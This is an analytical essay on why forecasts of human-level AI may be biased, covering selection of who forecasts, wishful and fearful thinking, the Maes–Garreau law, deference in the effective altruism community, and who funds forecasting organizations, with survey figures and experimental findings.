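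Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public dataset didn't classify people as experts or non-experts. It recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and one of the eight options was "expert authority", which Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read as "is an expert". The dataset had 62 predictions with that label and 33 without it, matching the numbers of experts and non-experts in their paper.

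The "expert" label seems to have meant either that an expert had given an intuition without reasons or that a non-expert had relied on experts. An expert who argued from a model therefore ended up among the non-experts. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups, so the paper was partly comparing people with themselves. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the mistake.

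The correction removed a reason to think that experts know no more than non-experts, but it didn't show that experts predict well, because the data don't record whether the predictions were right. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by each person's field, the groups no longer looked alike. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives median dates for the same four groups, treating each statement as a prediction of the year by which human-level AI would be more likely than not. The table combines these medians with Armstrong's percentages, which come from a slightly different version of the data.

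| Group | Median date (predictions since 2000) | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 2042 | 36% | 22% |

The median prediction from AGI researchers put human-level AI 18 years sooner than the median from other AI researchers. The medians rest on only about 40 statements made over at least 12 years, and the futurists and others together number twelve people. A colleague of Grace's quickly sorted people into the groups, using his knowledge of the field and some googling. The difference between the two groups of researchers is probably real, but its exact size is unreliable. AI Impacts also mentions a survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in which computer scientists and other academics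 gave fairly similar answers, so working near AI may matter less than choosing to work on AGI.

Grace (2015) considered three explanations in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* AGI researchers might be overoptimistic about their own project, as people usually are. They might know more, because they are close enough to the work to see what others will learn later. Or optimists might have chosen the subfield, and Grace found it hard to imagine that this played no part.

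Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern. Overoptimism about a project might shrink every estimate by the same fraction. Selection would make the AGI researchers' estimates look like the wider field's with the late dates removed. Knowledge might produce a narrower band of dates, or gaps at dates that no well-informed person would choose. But Grace thought that all three would give similar curves and that all three roughly fitted the data. For example, the gap between the two groups of researchers grew from about five years among the most optimistic to at least sixty among the least optimistic. Selection would do that by removing people with late dates, but so would halving every estimate, because halving takes 50 years off an estimate of 100 years and only 5 off an estimate of 10.

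AI Impacts treated the gaps between groups' forecasts as a rough upper bound on selection bias, which came to as much as two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. But that bound holds only if expertise doesn't shift forecasts in the opposite direction. If working on AGI teaches people how hard it is, selection could have made their forecasts thirty years earlier and experience could have made them twelve years later, leaving the same eighteen-year gap.

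### Who takes part in tournaments and surveys

More recent organizers have recorded some information about their participants. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts on various dangers estimated the chance of global catastrophes. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an EA meetup, according to a passage from the tournament's report quoted in a reader's comment on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

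The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Attendance at effective altruism meetups doesn't necessarily explain this gap, because attending one meetup is a weak tie to the movement and 58% of the experts didn't report attending one. In the most extreme case, where every expert who attended gave a higher estimate than every expert who didn't, removing the attendees would lower the experts' median to what is now about the 29th percentile of their estimates. These figures don't show how the experts' estimates differed by attendance, so it is unclear whether removing the attendees would close the gap.

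Other results from the tournament suggest a difference in outlook that extends beyond AI. Experts on nuclear and biological risks gave AI a 2% chance of causing extinction, much closer to the AI experts' figure than to the superforecasters'. People who thought AI more dangerous also tended to think nuclear weapons and engineered diseases more dangerous. A general readiness to take catastrophe seriously could explain this more easily than knowledge of AI could, and a tournament about the end of the world might well attract experts who have that readiness. But the experts weren't just repeating EA's best-known numbers. They gave nuclear extinction a 0.55% chance, while Toby Ord, one of EA's founders, had given nuclear war a 0.1% chance of causing a broader category of disaster over a similar period.

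The experts were also much more likely to drop out (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters). One reader suggested that the experts who stayed may be unusually open to strange ideas, because spending months arguing with strangers about extinction is odd for an expert but not for a superforecaster. This is a guess, but the reader proposed testing it by measuring participants' personalities and by recruiting academics from unrelated fields as a comparison group.

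The organizers also found that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, and even though they were offered money for persuading others. In the model above, this means that months of argument removed very little of the initial leaning, though years of working on AI may remove more.

Surveys of AI researchers avoid part of the problem, because the organizers decide whom to invite. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports 2,778 responses to a 2023 survey of people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. This sample doesn't favour researchers who work on AGI or enjoy making predictions in public, but it still includes only people who chose to work on AI.

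Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, down from 17% in their 2022 survey. That is normal for a survey of this size, but it means the results could be heavily biased. If half of those who answered expected human-level AI before 2050, but only 30% of those who ignored the invitation did, the true share would be 33%. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this bias by paying participants and revealing little about the topic beforehand. They also checked for it afterwards and found that most groups had responded at similar rates.

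The survey does not seem to have mainly attracted believers, many of whom would already have spent a lot of time on the subject. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, and 10.3% about its effects on society. More than half said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. The EA-linked Open Philanthropy helped pay for the work, but the researchers published their questions and anonymized data, so anyone can check the analysis.

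The same data contain large differences that have no obvious connection to EA. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. The wording of the question mattered even more. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned some people to give the year by which the chance of human-level AI would reach 50%, and others to give the chance by a given year. In 2023, the first wording put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. Because the assignment was random, the wording caused this gap, which is about as large as the one between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the MIRI data.

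### Anthropic's staff and the public

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) reported in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of responding staff at the AI company Anthropic expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the research, describes the method. In August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the US population. Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own employees, from every department, without weighting. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. Counting the public's "don't know" answers as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery would have put the public's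 figure between 31% and 34%, so leaving them out made the gap look smaller than it might have been. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the public's figure was 44%.

Staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in both groups. They suspect that staff and the public have much the same idea of how the economy works but different experiences of AI. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults.

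Staff at AI companies see AI at work more than most people do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August the company's AI agents were doing six hours of interactive work for every hour its employees worked. An employee who watched that happen has evidence about the pace of change that a nurse or a bus driver lacks. Even if they agree about today's AI, they could disagree about AI in 2030 because only the employee has seen how quickly it improved.

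Selection explains the figures just as well. People who think AI will soon transform the world have more reason to apply to Anthropic than people who think it is mostly hype. Staff could have held the same views about 2030 before they were hired, and if the groups differed mainly in outlook, we would expect them to agree about the present. Employees also have a stake in the company's success, which is a separate reason for caution.

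Some of the gaps are weaker evidence than they appear. Staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030 on average, and US workers expected 28% of theirs. But the two groups do different jobs, and AI may well be able to do more of a programmer's work than a plumber's, so they could be making the same forecast about AI and both be right. The question about a Nobel-level discovery is a better test because everyone was predicting the same event.

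### Telling selection from knowledge

The most direct test would be to follow the same people from before they entered the field. If new employees already gave 91% on their first day, selection would explain nearly all of the gap. If they arrived with ordinary views and moved towards short timelines over the next two years, something about the job would have changed their minds, perhaps the knowledge they gained or the influence of their colleagues. Comparing new staff with veterans at one time would be easier but less reliable, because doubters may quit, which would make the remaining veterans seem to have changed their minds when they had not.

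Anthropic surveyed every department, so a breakdown by job could help as well. Accountants and cooks might join for the salary, and would be less likely than researchers to join because of a belief about AGI. If accountants who see the company's AI every day expect as much from AI as the researchers do, that would suggest the forecasts come more from experience with the AI than from who chooses to work there. A cleaner test would give a random half of a group of outside researchers access to unreleased models for several months, then compare the two halves' forecasts. Because access would be random, earlier optimism couldn't explain a difference.

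Accuracy can help separate the explanations, but only if it is measured carefully. When AI advances quickly, everyone who predicted early dates looks accurate, including people who know nothing about AI, and when it stalls they all look wrong. A better test is whether insiders are better than outsiders at predicting the order of milestones. If an insider expects each of ten milestones in half the time an outsider does, both predict the same order, and the insider may only be more optimistic. If the insider's order is different and proves more accurate, general optimism can't be the reason.

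The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could develop publishable mathematical theorems. If that order is wrong, neither optimism nor pessimism about AI in general can explain the mistake.

### How people become known as sceptics

Sceptics also select themselves, and journalists then choose among them. A producer who wants someone to argue with an AI enthusiast is unlikely to want a guest who says "probably about 30 years, but I'm not sure". In the earlier example, the most sceptical tenth have a mean forecast of about 47.5 years. If a debate paired typical members of the two extreme tenths, the guests would disagree by 35 years, even though two-thirds of the population are within ten years of the middle. If learning removes half of their leaning, the sceptical tenth still average about 39 years.

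There is a hint of this in the MIRI data, where half of the predictions from people outside AI and futurism were for human-level AI more than 75 years away. People in other fields seldom publish a date, and some of those who do may be writing because they think the experts are deluded, but there are too few of them to draw firmer conclusions. Overall, early dates seem more likely to be made public. Grace reports that people who make public predictions expect AI sooner than people sampled more randomly in surveys.

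A neuroscientist who doubts that AGI is near may understand something about brains that programmers have missed, just as a programmer may have seen a trend that neuroscientists haven't. Critics who attribute the programmer's view to selection but the neuroscientist's to knowledge need evidence for treating the two differently. Researchers could study both groups equally well by following people over time and checking the order of their predicted milestones.

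Superforecasters are chosen for their record, which may also introduce bias. Most of the questions in that record resolved within about two years, and most governments, borders and prices change little in that time. Such questions may reward people who usually bet against dramatic change, a habit that would make someone excellent at forecasting elections but poor at forecasting a technology that improves quickly. It's also possible that superforecasters are just better at weighing evidence, and that their low estimates of danger from AI reflect this. Tournament records could help to distinguish these explanations by showing whether the winners did as well on the few questions where something dramatic happened as on the many where nothing dramatic did.

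## Whether hope and fear move the predicted dates

Selection could make AI forecasters' predicted dates early even if every one of them reasoned perfectly. Critics also charge that forecasters believe what they want to believe, which would be a flaw in their reasoning. Someone who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing might accept a weak argument that it will arrive by 2035, and look hard for flaws in a strong argument that it won't. Psychologists call this desirability bias, meaning that wanting an outcome makes a person expect it more.

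### How a wish becomes a belief

Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, studied the process with a computer game. Their 84 participants watched televisions and telephones pass along a conveyor belt for as long as they liked, then judged which of the two the factory mostly made. Correct answers earned a reward. Each participant had also "invested" in one kind of factory, and won points whenever the game put them in it, whatever they answered. They therefore had a reason to hope for that factory, but no reason to choose it unless they thought it was the right answer.

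Players mistook 31% of the unwanted factories for wanted ones, but only 25% of the wanted factories for unwanted ones. They also settled on the welcome answer sooner and on weaker evidence. A statistical model of their choices suggested two causes: players leaned slightly towards the welcome answer before they had seen anything, and they gave welcome evidence more weight as it came in. A second study with 92 people had the same results.

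More evidence tends to correct an initial leaning, but it can worsen the error from giving favourable evidence too much weight. Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds on AGI by 2035, then reads ten pieces of evidence for it and ten against. Each piece should double or halve the odds, so they cancel out and the forecast should stay at 50%. If hope adds 10% to the weight of each favourable piece, the ten count as eleven, the odds become 2 to 1, and the forecast rises to 67%. After twenty pieces on each side, the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%, so an enthusiast who reads more could make a less accurate forecast than one who reads less.

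Forecasters make a different error when they stop as soon as they get a date they like. They may accept a welcome date from their first model without checking it, but recheck the assumptions and build another model if the date is unwelcome.

### What experiments have found

Before the US presidential election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) warns that this pattern doesn't prove that wishes change expectations. Voters may come to favour the candidate they think will win, or the same facts about a candidate may affect both their vote and their forecast. To rule out these explanations, experimenters have to decide which outcome each participant will want.

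Many experiments have used packs of cards to test whether wanting an outcome makes people more likely to predict it. In a 1951 experiment, a researcher told children how many picture cards each pack contained and asked whether they expected to draw one. When one card in ten was a picture card, almost half the children expected to draw it if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them one. The effect is smaller in adults. Krizan and Windschitl combined 12 samples of adults playing games of chance and found that the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it. If half of them predicted an unwanted card, for example, about 69% would predict a wanted one.

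The bias disappeared when experimenters asked how likely the outcome was instead of whether it would happen. Across nine samples, people's desires moved these judgements by an average of 0.01 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. In five samples with more lifelike events, the effect was still small, at 0.20. An effect of that size would move the average date by two years if it carried over to timelines with a standard deviation of ten years. The comparison is rough because these experiments were not about technology, but it suggests that hope affects a flat statement that AGI will arrive by 2030 more than a timeline that gives a probability for each date.

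Windschitl, Miller and colleagues, in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether this pattern arises because people mostly assess evidence fairly but choose the answer they want when a prediction feels like a guess. They raced toy cars down a sloping board and gave students a reason to prefer one team's cars. The students' preferences affected their predictions more when the two cars looked equally fast. Adding bumps and obstacles, which made the result more random, did not reliably increase the bias. Informed people disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, so a forecaster may well feel free to choose among the dates.

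*Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011) reports the experiment most like extrapolating a technological trend. Oxford students looked at charts of past wheat prices and predicted a future price between £4,000 and £16,000. "Farmers" would earn more if the price was high and "bakers" if it was low, and both earned a bonus for accuracy. The farmers' predictions were on average £452 higher than the bakers', about 4% of the possible range. The gap was wider on charts that left students less certain, and raising the maximum accuracy bonus from £1 to £5 did not reduce it. But a later team failed to replicate the result and found apparent pessimism instead, according to *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024).

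Forecasters may be less swayed by their wishes when they expect someone to check their answers, as Krizan and Windschitl suggest. If so, a prediction for next year would be less biased than one for 2060. These experiments concern events that participants can't influence. An engineer at an AI company who wants AGI by 2030 can help bring it about, so a small part of that optimism may be justified.

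### The Maes–Garreau law

The best-known accusation of wishful thinking about AI is that people predict technology will arrive just in time to save them. Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT's Media Lab, noticed that some of her male colleagues hoped to live forever by copying their minds into computers. In 1993 she gave a talk in Austria called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Her colleague Rodney Brooks later wrote that she had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted such copying, and had plotted their predicted dates against the years they would turn 70. By his account, the two matched for every person.

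Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can now check how many people she included, how closely the years matched, or whether she missed people who gave later dates.

In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 post on the blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* turned the story into a law named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope. The law is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's own lifetime. Kelly collected predictions of the singularity and found that about half met this condition, assuming that everyone lives to 100. This is weak support for the law, because a 35-year-old who lives to 100 has 65 years left, so even quite distant dates would count, and about half of the predictions still fell outside the predictor's lifetime.

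Kelly also offered an explanation that doesn't depend on fear of death. Technology changes so fast that people struggle to picture the world after they die, so they expect whatever they can imagine to happen within their lifetimes.

Later tests used MIRI's collection of public predictions about human-level AI. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* gives a correlation of −0.017 between a person's age and the number of years they expected to wait, so age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in waits. If everyone predicted AI for the year of their 80th birthday, the correlation would be −1, because each extra year of age would shorten the wait by a year. The law could still be true if something else hid its effect, for example if older people were also more sceptical of new technology, which pushed their predictions later.

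Kaj Sotala compared each predicted date with the year in which the predictor could expect to die. In the blog post *AI timeline predictions*, Stuart Armstrong reported that only 6 of 37 predictions (16%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The published version, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), gives 12 of 55 (22%). If people scattered their predictions evenly over a 50-year period that included their expected death, 20% would fall within that ten-year window, so both results are about what we would expect if the law were false.

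This is good evidence against the strict version of the law, in which people choose dates near the end of their lives. It is weaker evidence against the looser version, in which people who want to see AI choose any date within their expected lifetime. A 30-year-old who predicts AI in 20 years fits the looser version but fails Sotala's test. The correlation between age and predicted date is a better test of the looser version, because older people need to choose earlier dates to expect to see AI.

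Both tests are also weaker evidence about predictions of mind uploading, which Maes studied. AI Impacts points out that uploading might directly save a person from death, whereas human-level AI would not. A programmer who expects AI to write software and drive trucks has no special reason to want it before dying. Some of Maes's colleagues predicted nearly the same date for both, because they expected a superhuman AI to develop uploading immediately. But the MIRI data combine people like them with many others who may not have hoped to be saved this way, so the average could hide a strong effect in a few people.

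A better test would look only at people who have publicly said they hope AI will make them immortal. Those who have arranged to have their bodies frozen would be less suitable, because they have less need for the technology to arrive while they are alive.

### Why so many dates are about 20 years away

Armstrong and Sotala found a different pattern in the same data, with 34 of the 95 dated predictions placing human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The time spans looked much the same in the 15 predictions that had already failed, most of which were made before the slump in AI research of the 1980s and 1990s. Grace's correction of the expert labels doesn't affect this cluster, because it includes both experts and non-experts.

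A wish to see AI could produce such a cluster, and so could a wish for professional credit. Armstrong and Sotala describe a common explanation that researchers predict AI in about 20 years because that is soon enough to make their work seem relevant but too late to be proved wrong during their careers. The data on age count against this explanation. A 60-year-old could predict AI in ten years and expect to be retired by then, while a 30-year-old would have to say 35 years or more. If many people reasoned this way, older predictors would give noticeably shorter waits, and they don't.

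Some of the cluster may come from how Armstrong recorded the predictions. He replaced each range with its midpoint, so if he read "within forty years" as a range, it became a prediction of 20 years. People who thought AI impossible gave no date, so the most sceptical answers are missing.

People who expect AI soon also seem more likely to publish a date, which could skew published predictions early. "Twenty years" is a convenient round number for anyone who thinks a technology is possible but can't yet see how to build it.

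The cluster suggests that many people did not base their dates on the state of the technology, because the technology changed greatly between the 1950s and 2012 but the usual predicted wait did not. It doesn't show whether hope, habit or the choice of whose predictions to record was responsible.

### When forecasters dread what they predict

Safety advocates who think superintelligence may kill everyone presumably don't want it to arrive soon. Wishful thinking, if they are prone to it, should make their predicted dates too late.

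Experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, with 1,714 participants in total, give some reason to expect that hope and fear move the predicted dates. In one experiment, people briefly saw a striped pattern and said which way it tilted. One tilt carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock, whatever they answered. People were worse at recognizing that pattern, as if they preferred not to see it. The same happened when the threat was losing money, and the effect was larger when the pattern was harder to read. The effect disappeared when the experimenters offered gains instead of losses. Higher pay for accuracy reduced it only in a task where people could get clearer evidence by trying harder. Forecasters may be unable to get clearer evidence that way about when superintelligence will arrive, because the question is so open.

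Anxiety can also have the opposite effect. In *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions*, Globig, Witte and colleagues (2021) used the factory game again, but first told some participants that they would have to give a speech to a panel of judges afterwards. These participants became more anxious, and then needed weaker evidence to conclude that they were in the factory where they would lose points. The speech had nothing to do with factories, so a generally anxious forecaster might also accept signs of approaching danger too readily.

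These findings are compatible, because the people facing a shock dreaded the thing they were judging, while the people facing a speech were anxious about something else. A forecaster who worries about AI all day may be in both positions, and the experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

Globig and colleagues think that such vigilance may be useful. Someone who hears a pop in a dark alley loses little by running if it was a champagne cork, but may die by staying if it was a gunshot. This is a reason to act early, but it needn't change the estimate of the danger. People insure their houses without expecting them to burn down, and a safety advocate can prepare for superintelligence in 2030 while giving it a 10% chance. Vigilance distorts the forecast only if the urge to prepare leads the advocate to raise that 10% to, say, 30%.

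Wanting their work to be important could also lead people to shorten their timelines. Someone who has left a career in medicine for AI safety would find it painful to learn that the danger is a century away. Mayraz cites a 1968 study in which people became more confident that a horse would win once they had bet on it, perhaps because a loss would reflect badly on their judgement. Changing careers is a much larger commitment than betting on a horse. But a date two years away would leave no time for the work to help, so this motive should favour dates that are near enough to be urgent but far enough off for the work to succeed.

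Advocates may also announce earlier dates than they privately believe likely, hoping that governments will act. That would make their public statements less reliable without affecting their beliefs.

All these accounts of fear are conjecture when applied to AI forecasters. They rest on experiments with patterns and factories, on a study of gamblers, or on plausibility alone. The tests of the Maes–Garreau law did examine AI predictions, but they were designed to detect people who wanted AI within their lifetimes and would miss someone who predicted it early out of fear.

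AI Impacts proposes checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it soon. Such a link would be suggestive, but it would have the same weakness as the figures for Roosevelt and Hoover. Finding no link would be ambiguous too. Some accelerationists and some doomers give equally early dates, which could mean that feelings hardly matter or that hope and fear both make the dates earlier.

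People like Yudkowsky, who went from wanting superintelligence to fearing it, would make a better test. If wishes strongly influence predicted dates, these people should have moved their dates later when they changed their minds, by more than new evidence about the technology could explain. If fear has the stronger effect, they should have moved their dates earlier.

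## How views spread within the community

A forecaster with no strong hopes or fears about superintelligence can still give a biased date for its arrival by repeating someone else's. Deference means adopting a view because trusted people hold it, without working through the reasons. Everyone does this, usually sensibly, since few people could check a drug trial or a climate model themselves. It causes trouble when readers count these adopted opinions as independent.

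### How a few estimates become a consensus

Suppose a respected researcher publishes a 40% chance of AGI by 2035. Ten other forecasters, judging from the evidence alone, would have given figures from 0% to 40%, with an average of 20%. Out of respect for the researcher, each moves halfway towards 40%, so their published figures run from 20% to 40% and average 30%. The average of all eleven forecasts is now 31% instead of 22%, and the ten are half as spread out, so the group appears both more certain of its estimate and more confident that AGI will come early. If the researcher takes the ten forecasts as support and goes up to 50%, the others may raise theirs again, though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

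A standard formula shows how much information such a group provides. Let σ² be the variance of one forecaster's errors, and let ρ be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same mistake. The average of n independent forecasts has an error variance of σ²/n. Correlation raises this to σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, because shared errors don't cancel out. The number of independent forecasters who would do equally well is therefore

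effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Fifty forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent forecasters (50/25.5). With a correlation of 0.1, they provide as much as between eight and nine (50/5.9). Adding people soon stops helping because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so even a thousand forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only about two.

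No one seems to have measured ρ for AI timelines. Doing so would require many forecasts by the same people on questions that have since resolved. Deference is only one possible cause of correlation, since forecasters who have never met may extend the same graph or share an assumption. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on AI improving itself faster and faster. If that never happens, forecasts that depend on it will all be too early, however carefully each person worked them out.

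The formula doesn't show whether a group's average forecast is too early or too late. A low effective number means that the average could be further from the truth than the number of forecasters suggests.

### Evidence that people defer

Much of the evidence for deference in EA comes from people who know the movement well. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people gave Yudkowsky's estimates too much weight, either directly or through "deference cascades", in which people trust those who have themselves deferred. Yudkowsky had recently published "Death with Dignity", an essay that treated human extinction from AI as almost certain. In later reflections, Garfinkel pointed out that the essay caused a great stir without offering substantial new arguments, and doubted that it could have had this effect if anyone else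 had written it.

This is good evidence that people give weight to Yudkowsky's opinion apart from his reasons. It is weaker evidence that they changed their estimates, since readers can be upset by an essay or argue about it for weeks without revising them.

Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's record didn't justify so much trust. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that could reprogram itself and needed little computing power. AI has since depended on huge amounts of computing power and data.

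Garfinkel said that he had picked these examples because they were bad. He later conceded that they couldn't settle how much people should defer to Yudkowsky, but still thought they showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

One critic replied that original thinkers can be expected to have mixed records, because people who make no bold claims have none to get wrong. The critic gave much more weight to the EA community's strong move towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. How much weight that move deserves depends on why it happened. It is strong evidence if hundreds of people checked the arguments and found them convincing, but if they moved because they admired Yudkowsky, their agreement is one person's opinion counted hundreds of times. Holden Karnofsky's agreement is stronger evidence than most people's, because he publicly dismissed the danger at first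 and later wrote an analysis of why he had done so.

The same critic distinguished the estimate a person reaches alone from the one they hold after considering other people's views. If forecasters published both, readers could average the estimates reached alone and avoid counting the same opinion twice.

A late 2025 post on the EA Forum, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, describes members who know little about AI and trust that the community is probably right. It gives no count of them. Its main argument, that AI was nowhere near AGI and that a financial crash would expose this, has held up poorly. Within a year, AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the hardest in mathematics. Its account of how some members formed their views could still be right, since people can also take correct opinions on trust.

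The computer scientist Cal Newport offers a different account in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* (2025). He says that rationalists spent years asking what would happen *if* someone built superintelligence, then began asking what would happen *when* someone did after ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and anything suddenly seemed possible. In his view, their long focus on the danger led them to seize on the idea that events had proved them right and that they might save humanity. Newport compares them to scientists who debate how to fence in a cloned Tyrannosaurus before anyone can clone one.

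Newport qualifies this history with "as best I can tell" and cites no survey or change in anyone's published estimates. The history is also incomplete, because Yudkowsky was giving dates two decades before ChatGPT. ChatGPT was also evidence about AI, so careful forecasters would have become more confident too. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could measure how much individual rationalists' probabilities changed from before 2022 to after it, and compare that with the change among AI experts outside the community. If the rationalists moved much further on the same evidence, that would support Newport's account.

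An AI safety researcher objected in the comments, though he shares Newport's doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. He put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at about 50% and thought that was reason enough to plan for it. But we can't tell from his argument how other people arrived at the dates they predict.

### What dissent could cost

Some people may keep quiet about their doubts, including researchers who live on one-year grants. EA Funds is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and launching a Transformative AI Fund, which will mainly support AI safety and governance and will also pay for forecasting. If a grantee told such a funder that transformative AI was 60 years away, they would be implying that their own work could wait. This would make their next application harder to write, even if nobody threatened them.

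A researcher's friends, housemates and referees may all work on the same problem, so an unwelcome conclusion could put both friendships and a salary at risk. Status matters too, since conferences have more reason to invite someone whose subject seems urgent. But Garfinkel worried that extreme estimates make the community look cultish and drive away recruits, so members who want outsiders' respect have a reason to give lower ones.

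The same few people can also have influence at several organizations. METR's 2024 profile *Holden Karnofsky* lists him as an unpaid adviser to METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do. It also notes that he co-founded Open Philanthropy, was then its director of AI strategy, and is married to Anthropic's president. METR disclosed these ties itself, so readers can take them into account, but they can't tell how a forecast would have looked without them.

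AI companies and their investors have at least as much reason as safety researchers to favour early dates, since it is easier to raise money for data centres with a forecast of 2030 than with one of 2060. So when a safety researcher and a chief executive agree on 2030, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Their incentives differ on danger, because a high estimate of extinction risk makes safety grants look more valuable but also gives regulators a reason to restrict what the companies sell.

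All of this describes pressures that people face but doesn't show how many give in to them. A survey could randomly assign half of a group to give signed forecasts and the other half to give anonymous ones. If the anonymous forecasts had later dates, fear of the consequences would be a likely reason.

### Who pays for the measurements

Several organizations that collect forecasts, or the data behind them, depend on donors linked to EA. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, is the clearest case. Its *Our funding* page lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, totaling about $47.8 million, nearly half of it from October 2026. Epoch has also worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and investment firms, and it keeps part of its money in AI and semiconductor shares. It says it seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

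The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, has received about $7.4 million from the same funder, then called Open Philanthropy. The funder's *Forecasting Research Institute Science of Forecasting* lists $6.3 million, and its *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* lists just over $1 million for a panel of AI experts. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2026) lists a 2022 grant of $5.5 million to Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts.

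METR has a broader mix of donors. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, whose backers include the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR now lists some EA-linked funds alongside mainstream foundations such as Pew and Packard. It takes no money from AI companies, though they give it extensive free access to their models.

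Donors could more easily influence which questions these organizations study than what answers they reach. A funder that cares about catastrophe will pay for tests of dangerous abilities, and the results may give readers a lopsided picture even if every test is accurate. The published findings don't always suit people who expect rapid change. For example, METR's *Why donate?* describes a randomized trial in which experienced programmers systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped them.

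Coefficient Giving has also funded at least one prominent sceptic. Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark* records $863,143 for a project led by Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a "normal technology". In July, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) still defended that view, with the caveat that it might not hold after a break such as self-improving AI. The grant was for measuring how well AI can do AI research, which could show whether such a break is coming. It is good evidence that the funder will pay a critic to gather data, but it is of little help in judging the position of a junior researcher without a professorship.

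### Disagreement among insiders

People close to the community disagree publicly about AI timelines. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. They differed mainly over whether AI could keep speeding up AI research with a fixed supply of chips. Many forecasts assume that it could, so they could all be wrong together.

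Erdil previously worked at Epoch, which published *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, where he and a colleague, Matthew Barnett, contrasted their timelines. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil and another former colleague said they expected AGI to take three more decades. By then they were starting Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Predicting a late date for AGI evidently didn't stop Erdil from working at an organization that relied on EA money, or from finding a job at a leading AI company afterwards.

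That is a single example, and it comes from a successful career. A median forecast of 2040 is also early enough to justify most of what the community does, and Patel was surprised by how much the two guests agreed on. Someone who predicted full automation in 2150 would be a better test of whether dissent harms a career.

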